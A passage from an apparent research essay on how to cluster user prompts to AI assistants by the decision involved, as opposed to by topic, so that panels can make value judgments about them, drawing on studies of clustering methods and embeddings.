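Many areas of life have their own norms. A teacher, for example, may have good reason not to give a student the answer. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that roles such as doctor and parent bring their own values. They expect those values to matter for language models too, because people in these roles will ask the models for advice. A panel judging medical prompts could then draw on norms that a panel judging personal finance prompts would rarely need.

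Topics are also easy to recover. Clio put 94% of invented conversations in the right topic category, and several studies found that embeddings capture topic more readily than intent.

Finally, topics are easy to audit because people can agree on what a prompt is about even when they disagree on how to answer it. Two reviewers with opposite views on hiding pills in food will both say that P1 (a father refuses his pills) is about medicine. They may not agree that P1 belongs with P2 (a sister spends her savings on a psychic), because that grouping assumes both users want to override someone's wishes, and one reviewer may see P1 as ordinary family care. A company that has to defend its groups to outsiders could reasonably prefer categories that few people dispute.

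### Values that Claude expresses in different tasks

The largest body of evidence that values vary with subject comes from Huang and colleagues, who screened Claude conversations and kept the 308,210 that involved subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each one and listed the values the assistant expressed, including those its choices only implied. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't match its description and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the list might include "personal agency". The lists contained 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. A smaller model labelled the user's task.

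Huang and colleagues then looked for values that occurred with a task more often than chance would predict. For value *i* and task *j*, they calculated an adjusted residual:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{O_{ij}-E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}}$$

*O* is the number of times the value and the task occurred together, and *E* is the number expected if they were unrelated. *pᵢ* is the share of all observations with that value, and *pⱼ* is the share with that task. If values and tasks were unrelated, most residuals would lie between −2 and 2. The researchers used a stricter threshold because they tested many pairs.

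Some residuals were very large, such as 24.55 for "historical accuracy" in the analysis of controversial historical events and 20.73 for "creative collaboration" in science fiction writing. Claude also expressed "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when users asked for relationship advice, and "human agency" when they discussed technology ethics.

A large residual is strong evidence of an association, but the value may still be uncommon in that task. In a table of 300,000 observations, a value and a task that each account for 1% would occur together about 30 times by chance. If they occurred together 163 times, the residual would be about 24.5, yet the value would appear in only 5% of that task's 3,000 observations. The same proportions in a table one tenth the size would give a residual of about 7.8. These scores therefore can't show that a single value should govern every prompt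 in a category.

These results also describe how a model behaves, not what people think is right. Anthropic trained Claude to respond in certain ways, and if Claude brought up boundaries too readily in relationship advice, the association between the two would look just as strong. A developer who built situation types from these results would be using the assistant's current habits to decide how it should behave.

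The tasks aren't pure topics either, since "relationship advice" names both a subject and a kind of help. The values Claude expressed also varied with what the user cared about. When users expressed "authenticity", Claude tended to express it too, but it countered "deception" with "honesty" and "ethical integrity". Two people asking for relationship advice could therefore get very different responses if one wanted to rebuild trust and the other wanted to hide an affair. This evidence is less complete, because the model recorded users' values only when users stated them, and it recorded none in 54.9% of conversations.

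One finding does support grouping by topic. The value of autonomy differed by domain. In healthcare it appeared as "patient autonomy", with ethical limits, and at work as "team autonomy", which concerned performance. A judgment that the assistant should respect autonomy would need different details in each setting.

### Topics in everyday moral dilemmas

On Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole forum, people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment and vote, and after 18 hours the verdict in the top-scoring comment becomes the official one. Researchers can compare topics with these judgments, though the users are not a representative sample.

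*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) divided 102,998 of these posts into 70 clusters with LDA, a topic model that gives each post a probability for every cluster. Researchers named the clusters by hand and merged those with the same name. This left 47 topics, such as family, money and pets, which covered about 94% of the posts.

The researchers then asked 285 people to pick the topics that fitted individual posts, without letting their ethical judgment of the writer affect their choice. On new posts, participants picked the model's first choice 59.2% of the time and at least one of its top two 81.9% of the time. People can recognise these topics fairly well if a post can have more than one, so the researchers described each post by a pair of topics.

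Allowing pairs of topics makes the groups more precise but much more numerous. The 47 topics form 1,081 possible pairs, and 259 of these had at least 100 posts. The roughly 16,500 reviews in *CoVal* would average about 350 per topic, but only about 64 for each of those 259 pairs.

Several topics can all be accurate and still miss what the person is asking. One person asked whether it was wrong to invent research experience for a PhD application. The model's four best topics for the post were education, school, money and mental health, none of which covers lying. A panel judging prompts about education would probably think of homework and exams, and might never discuss whether the assistant should help someone deceive a university.

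Verdicts did vary with topic; posts about family, for instance, mostly received favourable ones. But favourable verdicts were common across the whole forum. In 2019, about 55% of posts received the most common verdict, which clears the writer. Even a minority of exceptions also makes any topic unsafe to use as a situation type.

The link between particular words and blame also varied by topic. Words related to independence went with favourable verdicts in posts about communication and money, but with blame in posts about time and work. This is some evidence that topic matters, since the same consideration may count for someone in one setting and against them in another. When family and money occurred together, comments that blamed the writer used the language of sanctity more often than they did for either topic alone, which suggests that judgments on single topics can't simply be added together.

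Nguyen and colleagues also compared the moral concerns in posts that received blame with those in posts that didn't, using a dictionary of words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Within the topics they examined, the two sets of posts raised largely the same concerns. Differences appeared mainly in the comments, where other users decided which details mattered. This makes grouping prompts by moral vocabulary look less promising, because an assistant sees only the user's account, without the comments. The dictionary is crude, however. None of its words appeared in 43% of the top-scoring comments, including one that criticised an employer for firing a bereaved worker without giving him a chance to improve.

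The forum provides little evidence about the hardest prompts an assistant receives, because its rules exclude conflicts about violence and reproductive autonomy, and the researchers found no separate topic for medical dilemmas. P1 would have had to go under a topic like family or food.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) includes severity ratings from 1 to 7 for 135 conflicts that people described from their own lives. Conflicts affecting strangers never scored above 5, so this topic gives some information about the stakes, but only about 30 of the conflicts fell under it. Nearly three quarters involved family or children, and their ratings covered the whole scale, so the topic alone doesn't show whether the problem is a minor annoyance or a serious danger to a child.

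### Small changes that shift judgments

A more direct way to test topic is to hold it constant and change something else. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *Between Rules and Reality*, did this with a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. They started with dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive", and had GPT-4o write slightly different versions. The two actions stayed the same. After manual review, the dataset had 302 original dilemmas and 585 variations of three kinds:

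- **Consequentialist** variations state the benefits of breaking the rule.
- **Emotional** variations describe the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve.
- **Relational** variations replace a stranger with someone close to the person making the choice.

In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The relational version replaces the group of hostages with "your family" and changes nothing else.

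Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to 22 language models. They asked each question in three formats and with the two actions in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60 answers per dilemma. They then measured how much a variation *v* changed the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action *a* in dilemma *x*:

$$\text{shift}=p(a\mid v(x))-p(a\mid x)$$

Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers ran these tests in November 2025 with the models' reasoning switched off, so newer models or longer reasoning might give different results.

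For value judgments, the human survey is more important. It had 132 participants and 20 dilemmas, and each participant saw only one version of each dilemma. In the original versions, an average of 56.8% chose to break the rule. All three variations raised that share:

| Variation | Change to the hostage dilemma | Average shift across 20 dilemmas | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The hostages are your family | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
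| Emotional | A recording carries their screams and pleas | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Consequentialist | The killing could prevent deaths and further crimes | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 |

A shift of 0.122 means that about one person in eight would choose differently if the stranger were a relative. On average, this increased an existing majority from 57% to 69%. But in 12 of the 20 original dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of participants chose to break the rule, and with opinion that divided, a shift of 12 points can change which side has the majority. A panel that saw only one version could then give a developer the wrong answer for the other.

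These figures probably overstate how much small changes matter in ordinary use, because Sauter and Schirmer chose ambiguous dilemmas and told participants to follow their first intuition. Most participants were under 35 and European. The study also had no control condition with morally irrelevant changes, so the extra text could explain some of the shift in the longer versions. This is less of a concern for the relational versions, which were about as long as the originals.

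The survey shows that judgments can change while the topic stays the same, but not that the two versions deserve different answers. People may be more willing to kill for their family than for strangers, but someone who believes in impartiality would say they shouldn't be. A description of screaming adds little that a reader couldn't already infer from the kidnapping. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how far a model should respond to such changes, and a panel could decide that an assistant should treat the two versions alike.

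The results are also a problem for grouping by decision, because the decision in every version is whether to kill the leader. No fixed list of details would separate all the cases that need separating. Averaged across models, stating the consequences shifted responses to dilemmas about cheating by only 0.4 points, while involving someone close shifted responses to dilemmas about depriving people of pleasure by 15.7 points.

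A developer can't rely on a language model to identify which details matter to people. Most models responded most strongly to stated consequences, which affected people least. Sauter and Schirmer selected the model from each provider that agreed best with people on the original dilemmas. For relational changes, the correlation between these models' shifts and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.43.

### P1 and P7

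In P7, a doctor has told the family to crush the pills of a father with dementia. The difference between P1 and P7 is easier to defend than the difference between strangers and family, because many people who reflected on both prompts would still want the assistant to raise the father's refusal in P1 and give practical help in P7.

Medical norms make this distinction because consent depends on whether a patient can understand and make the decision. A doctor would want to know about the refusal and the dementia before saying anything about crushing pills. This weakens the argument that professional norms favour grouping by topic, because a panel can use medical norms to decide which facts to look for in a medical prompt, and those facts often lead to different answers.

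Embeddings are still likely to place P1 and P7 close together. The simplest embedding is a list of how often each word occurs. It gives a cosine similarity of 0.59 between P1 and P7, but only 0.11 between P1 and P2, which share only the words "my" and "I". The original hostage dilemma and its family version score 0.94. Modern embeddings represent meaning as well as wording, so they should better reflect that P1 and P2 both involve interfering with a relative's choice. But most of the content of P1 and P7 is still the same.

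Sauter and Schirmer's data can't show how close modern embeddings place a dilemma and its variation. They report average similarities of 0.23 to 0.30 for scenario descriptions, but these appear to be between different dilemmas in the same set. A developer could easily measure this by embedding each original dilemma and its variation, then comparing their similarity with that of unrelated dilemmas.

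### Training embeddings on moral labels

Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, tested whether embeddings group texts by moral concern. They used 35,108 tweets from a public collection on subjects such as the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled each tweet as non-moral or with one or more of ten moral elements from moral foundations theory. The elements form five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

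The researchers compared three versions of an embedding model called SimCSE. One was off the shelf, another was trained further on the tweets without their labels, and the third was trained further on the tweets with their labels. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between tweets with each pair of labels.

Only the version trained with labels produced meaningful similarities. On the training tweets, two tweets about care had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a care tweet and a fairness tweet and 0.05 for a care tweet and a cheating tweet. The pattern was similar on tweets held out of training. The off-the-shelf model and the one trained without labels did not clearly group tweets by moral element, so training on more moral text was not enough to produce the grouping.

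Training with labels uses sets of three texts: a reference, a text with the same labels that should be close to it, and one with different labels that should be further away. For a reference *a*, a match *m* and a mismatch *n*, a simplified version of the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(a,m)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(a,m)/\tau}+e^{\cos(a,n)/\tau}}$$

The constant *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. A developer could apply this to value judgments by using P1 as the reference, P2 as the match and P7 as the mismatch. If P1 had a similarity of 0.2 with P2 and 0.8 with P7, and *τ* were 0.1, the loss would be about 6.0. If training changed these similarities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss would fall to about 0.02, and the embedding would group these three prompts by judgment instead of topic.

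But someone first has to decide that P2 is the match, and grouping was supposed to save people from making that kind of judgment thousands of times. At least three annotators labelled each tweet in the collection, for a total of more than 105,000 readings. Prompts might need fewer readings if a model could learn the distinction from a small labelled set, but Park and colleagues' results don't show how many labels are necessary.

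Off-the-shelf embeddings did capture some moral meaning. When the researchers used k-means to sort words from a moral dictionary into ten clusters, purity was 0.56 for the off-the-shelf model, 0.45 for the one trained without labels and 0.71 for the one trained with them. A single word such as "loyal" has little meaning besides its moral one, whereas a tweet also has a subject. An embedding can also contain information about a moral attribute without grouping texts by it.

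The labels are very different from value judgments. A moral element describes the concern a text raises, and two texts that raise the same concern can need different responses. For example, annotators might label both P1 and P7 as care, even though they need different responses.

Subject matter also affected the trained embedding. Care and purity were unexpectedly similar, apparently because tweets about hurricane relief often mentioned God. Betrayal and subversion were similar too, and tweets in both categories often included the words "Obama" and "protest". The held-out tweets came from the same seven collections as the training tweets, so they don't show whether the embedding would recognise betrayal in a conversation about a marriage. A developer who trained an embedding on judgments about medicine would need to test it on other subjects before trusting it to group P1 with P2.

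### Values that apply across topics

Splitting prompts by topic would be harmless if the values that people endorsed in one subject rarely applied in another. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this during their trial of Moral Graph Elicitation. Each participant had picked one of three scenarios (abortion, parenting or the January 6th weapons). Participants then saw a mix of values cards from all three and chose the ones they thought wise to apply in their own scenario.

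Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others, so knowing which scenario a card came from didn't help predict whether a participant would endorse it. At first sight, this is strong evidence that values apply across topics.

However, the software had already narrowed the choice. It started with the 12 cards with the most votes relative to how often people had seen them, plus the 12 newest. It then ranked these by how close their embeddings were to the participant's own card and showed the nearest six. So someone whose card was about helping the girl considering an abortion reach her own decision would tend to see cards about independence, including some from the parenting scenario. A parenting card about firm discipline would probably have ranked too low to appear.

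The test shows that people accept some values from other topics when those values resemble one they already hold, but not how often a typical value from one topic would suit another. Three scenarios are also too few to cover the range of subjects in real prompts. A fairer test would show participants randomly selected cards from each scenario, regardless of popularity or similarity. If the two percentages were still nearly equal across a few dozen scenarios, that would be a good reason to collect values across topics.

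A panel that agrees on a value must still decide what an assistant should do. For both P1 and P2, it might decide that the assistant should ask why the other person is making this choice, suggest that the user talk to them openly, and avoid helping the user act behind their back. Separate panels for medicine and money would each have to work this out.

But the prompts also differ in ways that an assistant applying only the shared judgment would miss. In P1 the father's health is at risk, and some tablets are dangerous to crush. In P2 the sister's savings are at risk, and a bank will normally need her permission or some legal authority before it blocks her card. A developer could attach guidance about overriding someone's wishes to both prompts and attach the warning about crushing tablets to the medicine topic, where it would also apply to P7. A single partition can't do this, so the developer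 would need to record topic and decision separately.

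## Grouping by the decision through summaries and written category definitions

To record a prompt's decision separately from its topic, a developer must first find the decision. The simplest way is to keep the embedding model and clustering algorithm but change the question the summariser answers. If the question were about the user's prompting style, one of Tamkin and colleagues' examples, a terse request for a recipe would be embedded near a terse request for code.

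Shao and colleagues used this flexibility to run 17 facets on the same set of Claude conversations. The facets included how critical the task was, how much friction the user met and how polite the exchange was. None of them describes the choice the user faces, so a developer has to write a facet for it.

### A decision facet

A decision facet is a short description of the user's choice, written by a language model and used for grouping in place of the topic. The prompt for it could read:

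> Is the user choosing between courses of action? If not, answer "No decision". If so, complete this sentence in at most 15 words: "The user is deciding whether to…" Refer to other people only as a relative, partner, friend, colleague or stranger. Include any refusal or agreement that the user mentions. Name what is at stake. Do not suggest that either option is right.

The prompt allows "No decision" because a model told to describe a choice tends to find one even when there is none. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) takes a similar precaution when labeling the topics of long conversations. Its prompt has the model first check whether a stretch of conversation has one coherent topic, and requires an empty label if it does not.

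Good answers for the eight prompts would look like this:

| Prompts | The user is deciding whether to… |
|---|---|
| P1, P8 (father refuses pills) | act against a relative's refusal in order to protect his health |
| P2 (sister's savings) | act against a relative's choice in order to protect her savings |
| P3 (antidepressants, wife) | tell a partner a fact about the user's health |
| P4 (debt, fiancé) | tell a partner a fact about the user's finances |
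| P5, P6, P7 (dose, interest, doctor's instruction) | No decision |

Even simple word counts now group the prompts by decision. The similarity between P1 and P2 rises from 0.11 to 0.73 (8/11). P3 and P4 score 0.91, while no prompt about overriding someone scores above 0.27 with a prompt about disclosure. P8 is now grouped with P1 because the model answers in English. P7 is no longer in P1's group.

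These answers are invented, and a real model would be less consistent. It might write "sneak medication to a parent" for P1 and "intervene in a sibling's finances" for P2, and the embeddings would again reflect the topic more than the decision. The prompt limits the words for people and fixes the start of the sentence to reduce this variation. "No decision" is too broad to be a situation type because it covers everything from compound interest to hidden medication, so a developer still has to divide those prompts in some other way.

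### Goal-driven clustering

Another approach is to state the goal of the grouping and have a model write the categories. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, call this goal-driven clustering. The analyst supplies the texts, a goal in ordinary language and the number of clusters, *K*. Each cluster comes with a description that is either true or false of any given text. The method has three stages:

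1. **Propose.** A language model reads a random sample of the texts along with the goal, and suggests about eight descriptions. The software repeats this with other samples until it has 30 to 50 candidates.
2. **Assign.** A second model checks every text against every candidate and answers "Yes" or "No". Its instructions tell it to answer "No" when uncertain.
3. **Select.** An optimisation program picks the *K* candidates that come closest to covering each text exactly once.

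For the last stage, let *m*ₓ be the number of selected descriptions that fit text *x*. The program minimises the sum over all texts of

$$f(m_x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_x=0\\ 0 & \text{if } m_x=1\\ \lambda(m_x-1) & \text{if } m_x>1\end{cases}$$

The penalty is 1 for each text that no description fits and *λ* for each extra description that fits a text. Wang and colleagues usually set *λ* to 0.5. They then propose new candidates for the texts that no description fits, for five rounds in all. If the analyst wants a partition, a model picks the best description for each text that has several.

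Suppose the goal is to group the eight prompts by the choice the user faces, and the model proposes four descriptions:

| Candidate | Prompts it fits |
|---|---|
| A. Asks whether to act against another adult's wishes | P1, P2, P8 |
| B. Asks whether to tell a partner something | P3, P4 |
| C. Asks only for information or instructions | P5, P6, P7 |
| D. Concerns a relative or partner | P1, P2, P3, P4, P7, P8 |

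With *K* = 3, the program selects A, B and C with a penalty of 0, which gives the partition by decision. With *K* = 2, it selects C and D, whose only flaw is that both fit P7, for a penalty of 0.5. P1 to P4 then share a group, although P1 and P3 involve different decisions. The formula measures how close the selected categories come to covering each text exactly once, not whether the texts in a group need the same answer.

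The program also tends to pass over descriptions of rare situations. If 12 people in 50,000 have secretly stopped taking antidepressants, a description that fits only them can lower the total by at most 12, and almost any broader description will lower it more. A developer who has written a description for such a group can require the program to select it.

The assignment stage takes a lot of computation. With 30 candidate descriptions, 100,000 conversations need 3 million yes/no answers in the first round, compared with 100,000 summaries for a decision facet. A developer could choose the descriptions using a sample, then have a model sort the remaining conversations with one question each.

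### The test on topic, language and style

To test whether the method groups texts according to its goal, Wang and colleagues built a collection of texts that could be correctly grouped by topic, language or style. They chose four topics (such as a newly announced anime), four languages and four styles (Twitter, screenplay, rap and poem). A model wrote 16 texts for each of the 64 combinations, or 1,024 in total. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how pure the clusters are with how much of each category they capture, with 100 being perfect.

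| Goal | Random | LDA | E5 | Instructor | Goal-driven clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 27 | 28 | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| Language | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| Style | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |

E5 and Instructor are embedding models, used here with k-means. Both found the topics but did no better than chance on language and style, even though Instructor was given the goal as a written instruction. LDA, the older topic model, did well on language, probably because it uses word counts and the four languages share few words.

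The style result matters most here because style, like a decision, depends on the whole text rather than a few telltale words. With GPT-4 proposing categories and GPT-3.5 assigning texts to them, the score rose from 31 to 45. Today's models are far better, so 45 is a poor guide to what they could achieve. One of GPT-4's four "styles" was about incorporating foreign language, which is a different attribute from style. Topic could still end up in a list of decisions in the same way.

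Real collections are also less balanced than this one, where every topic appeared equally often in every style. For instance, refusals of treatment come up mainly in medical prompts, so a method that ignored the goal and sorted by topic could look better on real decisions than it did on these styles.

On 12 more realistic problems, such as sorting arguments in a debate about spanking, the eight selected descriptions covered an average of 66% of texts, and 60% fitted exactly one. Wang and colleagues concede that this is a serious limitation, but argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into an incoherent cluster. Someone still has to look at the remaining third, as with the texts HDBSCAN labels as noise. The method also sometimes strayed from its goal, as when it produced the category "employs rhetorical questions" for arguments against spanking. On encyclopedia articles,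 it merged animals and plants into biology. Wang and colleagues consider that mistake benign. It is benign for browsing, but not for grouping by decision, where the same kind of mistake would merge P1 with P7 because both concern hidden medication.

### What later methods improved

Later work shows that writing the categories is harder than applying them. *ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write category definitions from a sample and then assign each text to a category. On the Bank77 banking questions, the method was 68.3% accurate with its own categories and 88.8% accurate with the correct ones. On a set of tweets, changing only the order in which the model read the examples raised accuracy from 71.6% to 87.1%.

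This is encouraging for developers, because writing or correcting a few dozen definitions is much easier than sorting a million prompts. But assigning prompts by decision may be harder than assigning banking questions. Even when Xu and colleagues supplied the correct categories for YouTube comments about a coding tool, accuracy was only 80.0%.

ClusterFusion also draws its sample evenly from groups of similar embeddings, so that small groups are represented. If those embeddings reflect topic, the sample will include rare topics but may still miss a rare decision within a common topic. A developer could instead use embeddings of the decision facet for this step.

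*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a team of AI agents, all of which receive the analyst's goal. Six or seven agents draft categories from different samples, and another merges the drafts. An auditor then tries to place texts that no agent has seen, rating its confidence from 1 to 5 or answering "none". Other agents investigate weak categories and check for overlaps and gaps. The written definitions must state the general concept instead of summarising the examples, and must explain borderline cases by a principle. These rules suit situation types too, since a definition that only lists examples gives little help with a new prompt.

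One of their tests grouped requests to a digital assistant, from the MASSIVE dataset, by intent and by subject. Given the correct number of groups, the method had an adjusted Rand index of 0.74 for 60 intents and 0.73 for 18 subject areas, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the best earlier methods. Across seven datasets, removing the stated goal lowered the index by only 0.05 on average, but the loss was greatest where a collection could reasonably be grouped in several ways, as prompts can.

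The method did much worse at grouping Reddit comments by emotion, with an index of 0.08, barely above chance. Every other method scored 0.06 or less. Like a decision, an emotion is often implied, and one comment can express several. So the method's success at sorting requests to set an alarm or play music is weak evidence that it could sort difficult personal choices.

### Grouping by the treatment needed

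Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks*, group conversations by what a system needs to do with them, which is close to the purpose of a situation type. They study assistants that save notes from past conversations. The most useful notes might cover the user's tastes after a casual chat, but the solution method after a maths problem, so no single note-taking instruction works best for every conversation.

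Their system, CluE, improves the instruction in rounds. One model first summarises what the note-taker must extract from each conversation and why this is difficult, ignoring the subject and the dataset. A second model groups the summaries without using embeddings. A third analyses the successes and failures in each group, and a fourth combines these findings into a new instruction.

In one run, CluE started with seven groups and ended with four. It merged emotional context into user preferences because both require noticing things specific to the user, and it merged puzzles into technical problem-solving because both benefit from recording a chain of reasoning. A developer grouping prompts into situation types could likewise merge P1's group with P2's if the same guidance served both.

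CluE's final instruction improved performance by 9.04% over a simple starting instruction. A similar system that analysed the conversations without grouping them gained 2.11%. This comparison supports grouping, but it doesn't show that grouping by treatment beats grouping by topic. CluE could also score each note by whether it helped a model answer a later question, an advantage that a developer of situation types lacks because no such score exists for a value judgment.

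Two details of CluE would be risky to copy. Its instructions require at least two examples per group and assign any single example to the closest group, so an unusual case isn't treated separately. Its merging also went too far once, putting user preferences and translation in the same group. The model that wrote the final instruction separated them again, which suggests reviewing merged groups after writing their guidance.

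### The user's decision and the assistant's

In P1, the user is deciding whether to medicate a father covertly. The assistant has to decide whether to explain how, and what to raise first. The two decisions often go together, but not always. Consider two more invented prompts:

- **The taste question:** "My father refuses his pills, so I crush them into his food. What hides the taste?"
- **The bank email:** "My sister is spending her savings on a psychic. Should I email her bank as her and get her card blocked? Draft it for me."

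| Prompt | User's decision | Assistant's decision |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Whether to override a relative | Whether to help medicate an unwilling man |
| Taste question | None, already made | Whether to help medicate an unwilling man |
| P7 | None, already made | How to explain an agreed treatment safely |
| P2 | Whether to override a relative | How to advise on a family conflict |
| Bank email | Whether to override a relative | Whether to help impersonate someone |

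Grouping by the user's decision puts the taste question with P7, and P1 with the bank email. Grouping by the assistant's decision puts the taste question with P1 and gives the bank email its own group. The first grouping has a serious weakness, because it treats people who have already decided as if there were nothing to judge. Someone already hiding the pills would get a recipe, while someone asking whether to hide them would get a thoughtful answer.

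A value judgment is about what the assistant should do, so the assistant's decision seems the better basis for grouping. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a model may differ from those for a person in the same position, such as a therapist. But to describe the assistant's decision, a model must first judge which requests raise a problem. If it doesn't treat hiding pills as a problem, it will describe the question about their taste as a cooking question. The user's decision is easier to check against the text.

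A practical compromise is to record both the choice the user faces or has already made and the help requested, such as advice, instructions or a finished document. A reader can verify both. The taste question then becomes "acting against a relative's refusal" plus "instructions", which separates it from both P1 and P7. The drawback is that this creates more groups. With 50 kinds of choice and four kinds of help, there could be 200, each with a quarter as many reviews on average.

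The moral contexts in a moral graph are looser than either kind of decision, since several can apply at once. Klingefjord and colleagues show the difference in a sample conversation with a parent whose child doesn't want to take prescribed Ritalin. The parent first asks for help, then explains that the child hates how the drug feels and is bored at school, and finally admits to being overwhelmed. The decision stays much the same throughout, but by the end the parent's own state also matters, a change that can be recorded in a context but not in a decision facet.

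A context can also miss what a decision facet captures. "When advising someone in distress" could fit P1, P3 or a student who has failed an exam, but it doesn't show what each person is considering. Decisions are better for dividing up a collection because most short prompts have one main decision or none. Contexts work well as additional labels that adjust an answer.

### How decision descriptions fail

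Both the decision facet and goal-driven clustering depend on a model describing choices accurately. Four kinds of error are likely, and each can produce a fluent description that looks reasonable on its own:

| Prompt | Faulty description | Error |
|---|---|---|
| P6 (compound interest) | Deciding whether to start saving | Invents a decision |
| P3 (antidepressants, wife) | Deciding whether to tell a partner about a health matter | Omits the decision to stop treatment |
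| P1 (father refuses pills) | Deciding whether to deceive a vulnerable man | Adds a moral verdict |
| P1 (father refuses pills) | Deciding how to handle a family problem | Too abstract |

The clearest sign of invented decisions is too few "No decision" answers. In Anthropic's study of values, a screening model judged that 56% of conversations were mainly factual. If a decision facet yields a choice in nearly every conversation from a similar source, some of those choices are probably invented. To check, a developer can run it on 100 questions like P5 and P6 that people agree contain no choice. If the output contains no invented decisions, the true rate of invention on such questions is probably below 3%. Having the model quote the words that express the choice also helps, since P6, for example, contains nothing to support a decision about saving.

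Omitted decisions are harder to notice, because what the description does say is true. The description of P3 in the table of good answers also has this fault, because the model was told to describe only the choice still open. A panel that read it would discuss honesty in marriage and never learn that the user had stopped taking antidepressants. Long conversations carry the same risk, and Clio's summaries of them tended to keep the more harmful requests. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* divides long conversations into chunks, labels each one and keeps the majority label. This is sensible for finding the main topic, but it would leave out a serious choice mentioned only once. For a sample of prompts, a developer should have the model list every choice, including those the user has already acted on, and compare the list with the single description. If many lists have two or more entries,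 the facet should store them all.

A moral verdict in the description affects both the grouping and the panel. One model might describe P1 as a case of deceiving a vulnerable man, and another as a case of helping a sick father get the medicine he needs. The two descriptions would probably fall into different clusters, and each would bias a panel towards its verdict. Löwe and Silcock warn that a model's biases about what counts as a natural category carry over into the categories it writes. Searching for loaded words such as "deceive", "force" and "rescue" catches the obvious cases. A better check is to show the prompt and its description to two people who disagree about what the user should do. If only one of them accepts the description as fair, it needs rewriting.

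Abstract descriptions are the most likely to cause merging errors. For example, "Deciding how to handle a family problem" fits P1 to P4 equally well. A developer can test for this with the yes/no question from goal-driven clustering, by having a model check each description against a few hundred random prompts and looking closely at any description that fits a large share. Shao and colleagues used a related measure for whole facets, normalised entropy, which is 1 when every label is equally common and 0 when every conversation gets the same one. Several of their facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80. A facet with four labels that gave one of them to 97% of conversations would score 0.12.

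Neither measure shows whether a description has kept the detail that matters. To check this, a developer needs a small set of prompt pairs that people have already judged, such as P1 and P7, which need different answers, and P1 and P2, which arguably need the same one. The descriptions should separate the first pair and bring the second together. If more specific descriptions separate both pairs, the extra detail is probably about the topic.

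## Embeddings that follow an instruction

Grouping by a decision facet requires a language model to write a sentence about every prompt. Another option is to tell the embedding model which aspect of the text to represent. If told to represent the choice the user faces, the model would ideally place P1 (a father refuses his pills) closer to P2 (a sister spends her savings on a psychic) than to P7 (a doctor has told the family to crush the pills). Current methods can do something similar for a customer's mood or the country in a news story, but value judgments are harder.

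### Training on texts paired with instructions

In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced INSTRUCTOR, which embeds each text together with a description of the task. They wrote instructions for 330 tasks and trained the model on matching and mismatched pairs of texts, a method Park and colleagues later used with moral labels. On 70 test tasks, 66 of them new to the model, INSTRUCTOR beat the previous best by an average of 3.4%. But instructions don't always have much effect. In a test by Wang, Shang and Zhong, INSTRUCTOR failed to group texts by language or style.

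*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the instruction as a question about the text. Its model, InBedder, embeds the expected answer, so texts with the same answer should end up close together.

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent model, Qwen3-Embedding, which is a language model adapted to produce embeddings. For search, the software puts the instruction before the user's query and leaves the documents unchanged. A developer clustering prompts should therefore enter all of them as queries, so that the instruction applies to each one.

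The training data for Qwen3-Embedding included about 150 million pairs of texts written by a language model. For the second stage, the researchers kept about 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The training software also ignores a supposed mismatch if its similarity to the reference text exceeds the correct match's by more than 0.1, since it may really be a match. These rules suit search but would harm training on value judgments. If P1 had a similarity of 0.2 with P2 and 0.8 with P7, the first rule would remove P2 as a match and the second would ignore P7 as a mismatch, so the model would learn nothing from the prompts that best show the difference between topic and judgment.

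A high score on general benchmarks doesn't mean that a model follows instructions well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages*, compared 20 models and variants. InBedder came last on MTEB, a widely used collection of general tests, but had the highest average on two tests of following instructions, although several models beat it on one of the two. The exact rankings are doubtful because several pairs of different models have identical instruction scores, but the difference between InBedder's general and instruction results is large.

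### Transforming existing embeddings

An instruction-trained model has to embed the whole collection again for each new instruction. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, avoid this with GSTransform, which adapts embeddings that a developer already has:

1. A language model summarises a random sample of 3,000 texts according to the instruction.
2. The software embeds the summaries, and k-means divides them into 50 clusters.
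3. The language model writes a label for each cluster, then assigns one of the labels to each original text in the sample.
4. The software uses these labels to train a linear transformation of the original embeddings.
5. It applies the transformation to the rest of the collection.

For two texts *i* and *j* at distance *D* after the transformation, training reduces

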